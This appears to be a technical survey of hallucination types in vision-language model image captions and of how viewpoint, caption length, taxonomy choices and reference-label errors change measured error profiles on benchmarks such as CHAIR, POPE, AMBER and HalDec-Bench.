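# How viewpoint and caption length change hallucination types in vision-language models

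## The types of error in image descriptions

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about them and sort through drone footage. The text is usually fluent, but some of it is wrong. A hallucination is a statement in the model's text that the image contradicts or does not support. The model may name an object that is not there, give an object the wrong colour or position, or miscount objects. An error profile is the share or rate of each type of hallucination for a given model, image set and prompt. The camera's viewpoint and the length of the description may change this profile.

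### How a model writes a caption

Most VLMs combine an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch and its surroundings show. The projector, a small network, converts these vectors into the form that the language model takes as input. The language model then processes them much as it processes words. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) describes the widely studied model LLaVA-1.5-7B as having this structure. Its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14 (the 14 means patches of 14 by 14 pixels), its language model is Vicuna-7B, and its projector was trained to connect the two on 595,000 image-text pairs.

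The language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For an image *I*, a prompt *q* and a caption of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole caption is a product of single steps:

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid I,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(c_t \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1},I,q)$$

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. It does not revise earlier tokens. The model combines its inputs at each step through attention, which computes a weight for every image vector and every earlier token and adds up their contents in proportion to those weights. The weights sum to one, so more weight on earlier text leaves less for the image.

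The image can influence some words in a caption more than others. Sun and colleagues had LLaVA caption a picture, ran the same caption through the model again without the picture, and compared the probabilities token by token. For many tokens they were nearly identical, and the first words of a sentence depended on the picture more than the words after them. The test used a single image, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. It suggests that a model can write a wrong word because the preceding words made it likely, even when nothing in the picture resembles it. The wrong word then becomes part of the input for the words that follow. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that mentions apples where there are none and then describes their position relative to other things.

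### Five kinds of error in one drone caption

Basak, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) released the Labelled Illusion Dataset (LID) in *Aerial Mirage*. It contains VLM captions of drone images in which people marked the errors. The paper's supplement shows one caption, generated by InstructBLIP, with its labels. The caption describes a busy city street with cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. It gives the number of cars as "at least 10" and describes some of the motorcycles as standing at the roadside and others as moving. The labels record an object hallucination ("motorcycles"), a position hallucination and two missing categories, trees and street lights, but no count hallucination.

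Object hallucination means naming a thing that is not in the image, such as the motorcycles. Classification is harder when an object is present but misnamed. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (Basak, De and Desarkar, 2026) shows a drone image whose caption calls an auto-rickshaw a "car". Correcting that caption means replacing the noun, whereas an invented object requires deleting the whole phrase. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that detect caption errors, classifies a dog called a cat as Object and a flying bird in a picture without birds as Illusion. The LID label does not show whether the model invented the motorcycles or misread some of the bicycles, which it may have done.

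Attribute hallucination means giving an object in the image a wrong property, such as colour, material or state. If a caption calls a blue car red, annotators can easily spot the error when the car fills a third of the frame, but they may be unable to check the colour when the car is ten pixels long. Saito and colleagues let annotators answer "unknown" if an object was too small to recognise or if the sentence described something invisible, such as smell or wind. They excluded those sentences from the evaluation. This rule is sensible for everyday photographs, but on aerial images it would discard many more statements, quite possibly the ones that models get wrong most often.

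A spatial hallucination misstates the position of an object or the arrangement of two objects. The drone caption contains one, but LID flags position errors for the caption as a whole, so the label does not show which phrase is wrong. Some spatial words are also hard to judge because they assume a standpoint. "The car in front of the building" is clear from the pavement, but in a top-down image, taken from directly above, the car is beside the building, and whether it is in front depends on where the entrance is. The guidelines for the human-written captions in *Aerial Mirage* touch on this difficulty by requiring annotators to describe relative positions without using north, south, east or west.

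Count hallucination means stating a wrong number of things that are in the image. A model can keep its count errors low by being vague, since "at least 10 cars" is true of a street with ten cars or fifty, and "several" is even less likely to be wrong. The *Aerial Mirage* supplement labels it a count hallucination when LLaVA mentions "a giraffe" in a photograph of two, but one could equally say that the caption describes one giraffe correctly and omits the other.

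An omission leaves out something visible. It is worth recording separately from hallucination because it makes no false statement, but it is hard to decide what a caption should have mentioned. A one-line caption of a street can skip the trees without misleading anyone. However, *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts "target omission" as a hallucination, such as when a model fails to recognise vehicles entering a parking lot. Sun and colleagues allow that omission could count as a form of object hallucination, but one that gets less research attention. The detection prompt in the supplement to *ZINA* (2026) defines an object error as a "wrong or missing object", which is odd because the same prompt requires marking words in the caption, and a missing object has no word to mark. An explicit denial, such as writing that a street has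 no cars when it has some, is simpler to classify because the image contradicts it. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a work on remote-sensing questions, classifies such denials as object errors.

### Where published schemes draw the lines

Published schemes divide the errors differently from these five definitions, and they differ most on position. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, a dataset of texts with deliberately inserted errors, classify by the number of objects involved, so "door to the left of the image" is an attribute, while "mirror above the sink", which involves two objects, is a relationship. *RSHallu* (2026), a scheme for remote-sensing images, also lists position as an attribute, alongside colour and shape. Saito and colleagues have separate classes for Location, Direction (such as a caption that says a person faces left when they face right) and Relation. They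 classify "a cup on the table" as a Location error when the cup is on the floor. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls a nearly identical example an attribute hallucination.

Papers also differ in how they classify errors in number. Number counts as an attribute in the work of Sun and colleagues, in *Seeing Clearly without Training* and in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025). *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts number errors under detection, together with invented objects. In *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) treat number and location as basic facts about an object, so they class errors in either as object-level and errors in relations between objects as scene-level. Wada and colleagues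 added a class for number after a pilot with 200 samples turned up frequent number errors.

A picture shows one cup on the floor next to a table, and its description reads, "There are two cups on the table."

| Scheme | "two" | "on the table" |
|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues | Number | Location |
| Sun and colleagues | Attribute | Attribute |
| Chen and colleagues | Object-level | Scene-level |

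The same two mistakes give two attribute errors under one scheme and none under the other two.

The way errors are classified can change which type appears most common. Wada and colleagues had annotators mark errors in captions by several VLMs. For GPT-4o, 34.7% of the errors were attribute errors, 30.1% object errors, 10.0% number errors and 8.2% relation errors. The rest were misread text and wrong names. Sun and colleagues' scheme counts number and spatial relation errors as attribute errors, which raises the attribute share to 53.0%. Chen and colleagues instead count number errors as object errors, which raises the object share to 40.2% and puts it ahead of the attribute share. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, object errors lead attribute errors by 40.4% to 36.7% in the original classification, but attribute errors lead with 50.2% under Sun and colleagues' scheme. Two papers could therefore report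 attribute shares 18 percentage points apart for the same captions.

Schemes also differ in what they count as one error. If a caption says "an apple on the table" but the apple is somewhere else, *ZINA* annotators were instructed to mark only the word "on". Park and colleagues would mark both nouns and the words that relate them. They also exclude the attributes and relationships of an object that does not exist, so the invented motorcycles are an object error and their place at the roadside is not counted. A scheme without that rule could also record a spatial error, and the share of spatial errors would then rise whenever a model describes where its invented objects are. LID lists "motorcycles" as one hallucinated category, although the word occurs three times in the caption.

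When one paper reports mostly object errors on drone images and another reports mostly attribute errors on photographs, the difference may come from how the papers classify or count errors rather than from the viewpoint. Comparing them requires the same scheme and unit for both image sets, or labels detailed enough to be reclassified. Annotators still have to use judgement within a single scheme. Saito and colleagues warn that annotators disagree about what counts as a hallucination, and that the disagreement can be worse over the type and exact location of an error than over whether a sentence contains one.

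### What viewpoint and length consist of

Viewpoint has three parts that a photographer can change separately: tilt, height and rotation. Tilt is the angle at which the camera points down. A front-view image, taken from about eye level, has almost no tilt. An oblique aerial image is taken at a downward slant, so the sides of things are visible, while a top-down image shows mainly roofs and the tops of heads. Height is the camera's distance above the ground. Rotation is how far the camera is turned about its line of sight, which turns the whole picture within its frame. Nearly all eye-level photographs are upright, but a top-down image has no natural upright, so a car in it may point in any direction.

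These changes affect a VLM in at least two ways. First, they can make objects smaller in the image. If a drone with its camera pointing straight down doubles its height, a car on the ground shrinks to half its length in pixels and a quarter of its area. A car that was 28 pixels long in the input to LLaVA's encoder would go from spanning two patches to spanning one, which it shares with the road around it. *DDFAV* (2024), a remote-sensing dataset and benchmark, links object detectors' known weakness on small objects to hallucination in VLMs, and therefore includes a set of images with very small objects. Second, the changes can make the view less familiar, meaning less like the pictures in the training data, most of which come from about eye level. Size and viewing angle can vary separately, so tilting the camera can make a bus look unfamiliar without making it smaller. A phone held over a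 desk can photograph large objects from directly above, while a camera on a tower pointed towards the horizon may capture only tiny ones.

Ordinary drone collections do not separate these influences. Basak and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of aerial images to variation in scale, orientation and spatial distribution, to noise and tiny objects, and to an uneven mix of object classes. Drone collections differ from everyday photographs in all of these ways at once, and they also show different scenes. A higher error rate on drone images is therefore evidence that these differences matter as a group. Determining whether height or tilt is responsible requires an experiment that changes one of the three influences while keeping the scene fixed.

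Length also needs care, because the simplest measure, the number of words, doesn't show how many claims a caption makes. In the InstructBLIP caption, "adding to the lively atmosphere" adds words but gives an annotator almost nothing to check, while the sentence about the motorcycles makes several claims about where they are and whether they move. A caption with more claims has more chances of error, even if the model is no less accurate on each one. Suppose every claim had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. A caption with 5 claims would then contain at least one error 23% of the time, and a caption with 20 claims 64% of the time. Independence is a simplifying assumption, since an invented object tends to lead to further false claims, as the apples did.

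A claim's position in the caption can matter separately from the caption's total length, because a late claim has more of the model's own words before it. Relative position runs from 0 at the start of a caption to 1 at the end. LID places "motorcycles" at token 55 of 114, a relative position of 0.48, but the word first appears in the opening sentence, at about 0.13. The error would therefore count as early if logged by first mention, but as mid-caption if logged by the LID index.

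## Scoring captions against reference annotations

The easiest way to find errors in captions is to compare them with existing annotations of the same images. Most researchers use COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with human captions and boxes around objects of 80 classes. A script can then score any number of captions without anyone looking at the images again. However, this method finds little besides invented objects, and some of its scores get worse as captions get longer, even if the model is no less accurate.

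### CHAIR and coverage

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the most common score, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). One version counts object mentions and the other counts captions:

$$\text{CHAIRi}=\frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}\qquad \text{CHAIRs}=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

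Many papers add coverage, also under the names "recall" and "Cover":

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\text{annotated objects that the caption mentions}}{\text{all annotated objects}}$$

The script splits a caption into words, makes them singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms for the 80 classes, ignoring any word that is not on the list. "Player" counts as a person, for example, and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The script then checks whether each object is in the reference set for the image, which combines the object labels with the objects that people mentioned in their own captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because the script marked more correct mentions as hallucinations when it used only one. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables", and human captions leave out many visible objects.

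In one of their examples, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a photograph without a bench. The caption mentions three listed objects (person, cell phone and bench) and one is wrong, so CHAIRi is 1/3, or 33%, and CHAIRs is 100%. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores zero on both. For the two captions together, CHAIRi is 1/5, or 20%, and CHAIRs is 1/2, or 50%. If the reference set were person, cell phone, handbag and car, each caption would have a coverage of 2/4, or 50%.

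None of these numbers would change if a caption gave the woman the wrong coat colour, mentioned two women instead of one, or put her on the other side of the picture. In the InstructBLIP caption of the busy street, CHAIR could detect the invented motorcycles but not the position error. The missing trees would not lower coverage either, because COCO has no tree class.

Matching single words also produces false alarms. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, scored Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 COCO images. Of the 440 hallucinations that the script reported, 127 were false alarms. It counted the colour orange as the fruit, reduced "seated" and "tied" to "seat" and "tie", and counted "no dog" as a mention of a dog. For the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, only 9 of 431 were false alarms. Qwen3-VL's captions were more than three times as long, which gave the script more words to match wrongly. Removing the false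 alarms lowers CHAIRs from 57.8% to 46.0% for Qwen3-VL and from 50.0% to 49.4% for LLaVA, so Qwen3-VL scores better than LLaVA instead of worse. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) excludes "orange" from its main results to avoid confusing the colour with the fruit.

### Yes/no questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each of 500 COCO images gets six questions, three about annotated objects and three about objects missing from the annotations. POPE has three versions. The random version picks the absent objects by chance, the popular version picks the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial version picks those that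 most often appear with the objects in the image. InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. This suggests that the model bases its answers partly on which objects usually appear in such scenes.

POPE uses a fixed number of questions, so caption length cannot affect its score. Li and colleagues also argue that POPE is less sensitive to prompt wording than CHAIR. Across four phrasings of the question, LLaVA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. Across four phrasings of a caption prompt, its CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. But LLaVA's F1 may have been stable because the model answered "yes" to almost every question. It did so for at least 95% of the questions in their main test, and a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7%, since "yes" is correct half the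 time.

A model may mention an object in a caption but deny that it is present when asked directly. Li and colleagues found that only 5 of the 1,445 objects that MiniGPT-4 denied appeared in its captions. But most denied objects are absent ones that the model would never have mentioned. Wang and Lai instead asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL separately about each hallucinated object, and the models denied between 44% and 62% of them. A good score on POPE, which tests models with questions about whether particular objects are present, therefore doesn't guarantee accurate captions.

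*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the questions to errors about state (including colour), number and action, and about whether two objects touch. The questions do not test whether one object is to the left of another or behind it. AMBER's 1,004 images are annotated for 337 kinds of object, including background objects such as floors. AMBER separately scores captions with its own versions of CHAIR and coverage, plus "Hal", the share of captions with an error. These scores use only the list of objects, because Wang and colleagues could not be sure that models would describe attributes and relations in a form a script could check.

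They concluded from the questions that attributes are harder for models than existence. GPT-4V had an F1 of 94.5% on existence and 82.2% on attributes. But every existence question concerns an absent object, so a model that always answered "no" would get full marks, whereas on the attribute questions a model also loses marks for rejecting a true statement. It is fairer to compare the share of false suggestions that each model rejected. GPT-4V rejected 89.6% for objects, 90.6% for attributes and 90.3% for contact, so it did almost equally well on all three. LLaVA-1.5 rejected 71.5%, 51.0% and 60.2%, so it did have more trouble with attributes.

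### Matching without a fixed list

Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, replaced CHAIR's word list with a language model. The language model extracts the visible objects from the caption under test and from the human reference captions, together with any adjectives, and an object detector adds what it finds in the image. A second model turns each phrase into a vector, so that the similarity of two phrases becomes a number from 0 to 1. An algorithm then pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner, and the caption gets the score of its worst object:

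$$\text{ALOHa}=\min_{c\,\in\,\text{caption}}\text{ALOHa}_o(c)$$

ALOHa penalizes a caption less for mentioning a wolf where the references have a dog than for mentioning a potato. It also penalizes "purple shirt" if the references have a white shirt, but not "shirt" alone. It can therefore detect some wrong attributes, but a low score doesn't show whether the noun or the adjective is wrong. ALOHa doesn't penalize objects that the caption marks as uncertain, such as "possibly a Frisbee".

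To test ALOHa, Petryk and colleagues collected captions in which experts had marked the hallucinations. For captions with an error, ALOHa's lowest-scoring object was a real hallucination 20.3% of the time, while CHAIR found one in 6.7% of them. Both figures are low partly because the set includes wrong verbs and relations, which neither method can locate. CHAIR did better when the errors came from replacing one COCO object with another, locating 79% of them to ALOHa's 40%. On captions with objects beyond the COCO classes, CHAIR located 14% and ALOHa 45%. ALOHa is therefore better suited to unusual images, but it needs reference captions that describe the important details, and Petryk and colleagues leave wrong quantities and actions to future work.

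| Method | Objects | Attributes | Positions and relations | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 80 classes | No | No | No |
| POPE | 80 classes in the COCO version | No | No | No |
| AMBER, captions | 337 kinds | No | No | No |
| AMBER, questions | Yes | State and action | Contact only | Yes |
| ALOHa | No fixed list | Partly | No | No |

Therefore, none of these methods can produce a full error profile for captions. For example, a model that invented fewer objects but miscounted more would score better.

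### How length changes the scores

The earlier example of independent errors follows a general formula. If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, all *n* claims are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

$$P(\text{at least one error})=1-(1-p)^n$$

The expected number of errors is *np*. Dividing by the *n* claims gives *p* again, so the share of wrong claims does not depend on length. If every claim is a mention of a listed object, CHAIRs follows the formula and CHAIRi stays at *p*. With the 5% error rate from that example:

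| Claims per caption | Expected errors | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 5% |

A rise in CHAIRs with caption length is therefore not evidence that a model becomes less accurate. If the error rate did rise, CHAIRi would increase, or errors would make up a larger share of late mentions than of early ones. CHAIRs would also rise faster than the formula predicts for a constant *p*.

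Li and colleagues reported both scores for two prompts, "short caption" and "brief description". MiniGPT-4's average caption grew from 25 to 116 words. Its CHAIRs rose from 9.5% to 31.5% and its CHAIRi from 6.7% to 9.2%. If errors were independent, these scores would correspond to about 1.4 object mentions per short caption and 3.9 per long one. At a constant error rate of 6.7%, the extra mentions would have raised CHAIRs to about 24%. Roughly two thirds of the increase in CHAIRs would then come from the number of mentions, and the rest from a higher error rate per mention.

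That higher rate does not yet prove that length causes errors, because the prompt changed too, and a longer caption may move on to objects that are harder to recognise. Researchers disagree about whether detail itself causes errors. The InstructBLIP results still fit the general pattern, since its captions had about eight words with either prompt and its scores barely changed.

### Three scores for the same captions

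Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, give AMBER results for three unmodified models, in per cent:

| Model | CHAIR | Captions with an error (Hal) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.2 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.6 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Janus Pro | 6.3 | 37.5 | 65.6 |

Invented objects make up a much smaller share of the objects Qwen2-VL mentions than of those LLaVA-1.5 mentions, but slightly more of Qwen2-VL's captions contain at least one. This is possible because CHAIR divides by the number of objects mentioned, while Hal divides by the number of captions. Coverage divides by the number of annotated objects.

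Consider a hypothetical set of 100 images with 10 annotated objects each. Model A correctly mentions 5 objects per image and invents 63 in total, spread over 48 captions. Its coverage is 50%, its Hal is 48%, and 63 of the 563 objects it mentions, or 11.2%, are invented. Model B correctly mentions 7 objects per image and invents one object in each of 50 captions. Its coverage is 70% and its Hal is 50%, but only 50 of the 750 objects it mentions, or 6.7%, are invented. Model B invents fewer objects than model A, both in total and as a share of the objects mentioned, but they are spread over more captions.

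Longer lists of objects explain only part of the real figures. If errors were independent, LLaVA's CHAIR and Hal scores would imply about 5.5 object mentions per caption. Judging by coverage and CHAIR, Qwen2-VL mentions about 1.4 times as many different objects, or about 7.5. At an error rate of 6.6%, independent errors would then affect about 40% of its captions, not the observed 50%. LLaVA's errors may cluster in fewer captions, like those of model A. Repetition may also matter, because if every mention counts, naming the same real dog four times lowers CHAIR without reducing the number of invented objects.

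Wang and Lai's results support the second explanation, though they are for a later model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On AMBER, its CHAIR was almost the same as LLaVA-1.5's (7.6% and 7.7%), but its Hal was much higher (60.1% and 36.0%). When they counted each object only once per image, LLaVA-1.5's captions contained 3,334 real and 498 invented objects (13.0% invented), and Qwen3-VL's contained 5,258 and 1,034 (16.4%). Both percentages are well above the CHAIR scores, probably because the official score includes repeated mentions, which are mostly of real objects. Two models with the same CHAIR can therefore differ in how often they invent a new object.

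Prompt wording and decoding settings can also affect the scores. Wang and colleagues measured a CHAIR of 7.8% and a Hal of 36.4% for LLaVA-1.5, against 11.2% and 47.9% in the table. Coverage on AMBER was nearly the same in both papers, so the higher error rates did not come with more real objects. Wang and colleagues used the prompt "Describe this image." According to the supplement to *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, the later test asked for a description "in detail" and had the model draw each token at random according to its probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. In Zheng and colleagues' COCO results, random drawing raised LLaVA's CHAIRi from 14.6% to 18.8%, while the captions grew only 4% longer.

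### Errors in the reference labels

All these scores are reliable only if the labels are right. If an object is in the picture but missing from the reference set, a correct mention of it is counted as a hallucination. A model can also be marked correct for mentioning an object that isn't there, if an annotator labelled it by mistake.

For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the 500 COCO images in POPE. Of the original "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. The wrong "yes" labels mostly involved lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. The wrong "no" labels came from objects that were easy to overlook, including people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

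Even a 1.7% error rate in the labels can account for much of a good model's apparent error, because good models seldom say "yes" to an absent object. In *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for predicting where in an image a model should look, the original labels marked 234 of the answers in one group as wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of those answers were right, 41 belonged to ambiguous questions, and 56 were clear errors.

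Correcting the reference labels can also reveal model errors. On the random version of POPE, it roughly doubled the number of false "yes" answers for most models. Ovis2-4B, for example, went from 24 to 49. The models' answers about scooters and other lookalikes had matched the original annotations, but were wrong under the new labels. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first in average F1 with the original labels to tenth out of 17 models with the corrected ones.

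Missing labels affect CHAIR less than POPE because CHAIR also uses human captions, which may mention an unlabelled object. Scoring human captions with CHAIR is one way to estimate the remaining problem, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this check as common. If people appear to hallucinate, the labels are probably incomplete. The check only works if the reference set excludes the caption being tested, because otherwise every object the caption mentions would count as correct.

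Images taken from above probably make missing labels more common. The objects that COCO annotators overlooked were mostly small, hidden or in the background, and in a drone image taken from high up nearly everything is small. If a model is wrong on a share *p* of its mentions, and the reference set lacks a share *m* of the real objects it mentions, the measured error rate is

$$p+(1-p)\,m$$

With *p* = 5%, the measured rate is 6.9% if the labels lack 2% of those objects, and 24% if they lack 20%. These values of *m* are only illustrative, but they show that a model could appear more than three times as error-prone on drone images while being equally accurate. CHAIR reduces the effect for common objects, because one labelled car is enough to make "cars" correct even if the annotator missed forty others. But if an image contains only one pedestrian or bicycle and the annotator missed it, a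 correct mention counts as a hallucination.

AMBER's labels are more thorough, but they provide little evidence about this problem. Wang and colleagues chose images with clear content and discarded those that were too hard to annotate. When they reduced the resolution to a quarter, each of the four models they tested lost less than one percentage point on the combined AMBER score. The loss would probably have been larger if the images had contained many tiny objects.

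Missing labels can also distort the effect of length. A short caption usually names the main objects, which annotators rarely miss, while a long one may also mention people in the background. CHAIRi could then rise with length even if every additional mention were correct. To rule this out, someone has to check the later mentions against the image.

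## Human-labelled captions of ordinary photographs

In HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues collected about 104,300 sentences that people checked against images and labelled correct or incorrect. Of these, 16,800 are incorrect. About 11,200 of the sentences are prompts for image generators, so an error means the generator drew the wrong picture. The other 93,180 come from captions by ten VLMs, and about 14,000 of them are incorrect. Together with three other datasets of ordinary photographs, these caption sentences give a rough baseline for reading the results on aerial images.

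### How people labelled the sentences

The images come from COCO and CC12M, a large collection of pictures from the web. Saito and colleagues sorted them into 50 groups by visual similarity and took 40 from each group to get a varied set. They then asked each VLM for a detailed description, sometimes telling it to include only what was clearly visible.

Five annotators first labelled 100 images as a trial, and those who did poorly got no further work. The others labelled 1,000 to 2,000 images each, and the researchers checked every batch of about 200. The labels came from a vote that gave more weight to annotators who had proved reliable. Because hallucinations are easy to miss, the researchers reviewed a sentence themselves if one trusted annotator or any two annotators had marked it incorrect. Annotators also marked which words were wrong and chose a type for each error.

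The annotators often disagreed. In *AlignBench*, an earlier version of the dataset with six of the ten VLMs, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had five people label each sentence. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 77% of the time, but they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance because most sentences are correct. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. It was lowest for GPT-4o, at 0.22, which Saito and colleagues attribute to the model's rare errors being more ambiguous.

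HalDec-Bench rechecked 539 sentences after the reviews and found 97% of the labels correct. A 3% labelling error hardly matters for a model that gets a quarter of its sentences wrong, but it does for GPT-5, whose measured error rate is 6.5%. If 3% of GPT-5's labels were wrong, its true error rate could be as low as 3.5%, if they were all false alarms, or as high as 9.5%, if they were all missed errors.

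### Error rates per sentence and per caption

The first two columns of figures come from HalDec-Bench, and the last is their product.

| Model | Incorrect sentences | Sentences per caption | Incorrect sentences per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama-4 | 14.8% | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 11.2% | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3 | 9.9% | 4.7 | 0.5 |
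| CogVLM | 8.5% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 7.8% | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.6% | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 4.5 | 0.3 |

ShareGPT, a captioning model from 2023, produces about eight times as many incorrect sentences per caption as GPT-5. Its captions have nearly twice as many sentences, so its error rate per sentence is about four times GPT-5's. Its sentences are also longer (18.3 words on average, against 15.5), so its rate per word is about 3.5 times GPT-5's. CogVLM has almost as few incorrect sentences per caption as GPT-5, partly because its captions are the shortest. The newest models in the table date from 2025, and current models may well do better.

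The figures for the last four models added to the dataset are less certain. Judging by the sentence counts, people labelled about 500 captions from each of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, compared with about 2,000 from each of the others. GPT-5's rate is therefore based on only about 145 incorrect sentences. A single annotator labelled the captions by Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, and may have missed errors that a group would have caught.

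If errors were independent, GPT-5's rate of 6.5% per sentence would put at least one incorrect sentence in about 49% of its ten-sentence captions and about 26% of captions of its average length, 4.5 sentences. For ten-sentence captions by ShareGPT, the figure would be 95%.

Errors are probably not independent, because invented objects lead to further errors, as the apples did, and because some images are harder than others. Both effects concentrate errors in certain captions, so more captions have none. Suppose half the images were easy and half were hard, and GPT-5 got 2% of sentences wrong on the easy ones and 11% on the hard ones. The average would still be 6.5%, but only 44% of ten-sentence captions would contain an error.

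Real captions show such clustering. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 images from five domains and had Gemini-3-Pro describe them in captions averaging over 200 words. Annotators corrected only the factual errors, and a program located those errors by comparing the original and corrected captions. The annotators cross-checked their work, and the researchers sent back any batch that was less than 97% correct.

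The table compares the share of the 200 captions that contain at least one error with the share expected if the same number of errors fell on them at random.

| Domain | Words per caption | Errors | Captions with an error | With random placement | Main error types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 148 | 69 | 26% | 29% | Colour, category |
| Charts | 197 | 192 | 41% | 62% | Misread text |
| Screenshots | 196 | 274 | 68% | 75% | Misread text |
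| Posters | 257 | 576 | 90% | 94% | Spatial relation |
| Film frames | 214 | 613 | 88% | 95% | Spatial relation |

In every domain, fewer captions contain an error than would if errors were spread at random. Clustering may not explain the whole gap, since longer captions have more room for errors and the program may count one corrected claim as several errors. The gap is small for nature photographs, so clustering alone would probably not lower the 49% estimate by much.

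A bigger problem with that estimate may be that it assumes every sentence is equally likely to be wrong. In HalDec-Bench, the first sentence is less likely to be wrong than the next few, and the error rate falls again after the sixth. GPT-5's 6.5% comes mostly from captions much shorter than ten sentences, so it may not apply to longer ones.

Caption length does not explain the differences between domains in *DetailVerifyBench*. Gemini-3-Pro made about 0.2 errors per 100 words on nature photographs and 1.4 on film frames, six times as many. These rates do not represent images in general, because Wang and colleagues chose images likely to cause hallucinations.

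### Which types are most common

Attribute errors are the most common type for many of the models in HalDec-Bench, but the class is broad and includes wrong colours, sizes and actions. The dataset counts misnamed and invented objects separately, and combining them could make object errors more common than attribute errors for some models.

The evidence on how often models misread text is mixed. In *AlignBench*, Saito and colleagues found many such errors and suggested that small writing is difficult to read. In HalDec-Bench, text errors are the rarest type overall, at nearly 500, although the researchers describe text as a frequent source of mistakes for most models.

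Wada and colleagues had 211 people mark and classify errors in 6,854 captions, averaging 174 words, by twelve VLMs. The table shows the exact shares they report for each error type, as a proportion of all marked errors, for the whole dataset and for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

| Type | All twelve models | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 41.6% | 27.3% | 40.4% |
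| Attribute | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.7% |
| Number | 10.5% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| Relation | 9.1% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| Wrong name | 4.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Misread text | 3.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% |

Object errors are the most common type across the twelve models combined, unlike in HalDec-Bench. Two likely reasons are that Wada and colleagues put invented and misnamed objects in a single class and that their dataset includes older models such as BLIP-2 and GIT. The older models may also explain the low overall share of misread text, because a model can't misread text that it never quotes. The mix of errors therefore depends on what a model describes as well as how accurately it describes it.

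The most common type of error also depends on the images. *DetailVerifyBench* divides errors into ten types: number, colour, category, shape, material, spatial relation, scene, camera, misread text and other. Spatial relation errors are the most common overall, but 69% of errors come from posters and film frames and only 4% from nature photographs. In the nature photographs, the closest match to the everyday scenes in COCO, colour and category errors are the most common. The overall mix of error types would therefore be a misleading baseline for aerial photographs.

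People located the errors in this dataset, but Wang and colleagues do not specify whether people or a model sorted them into types. The dataset also has a synthetic version, for which Gemini-3-Flash inserted errors into corrected captions. The synthetic captions contain 86 scene errors and 92 camera errors, compared with 8 and 1 in the real captions. The synthetic counts reflect the instructions to Gemini-3-Flash, so they are not evidence of what VLMs get wrong when describing images.

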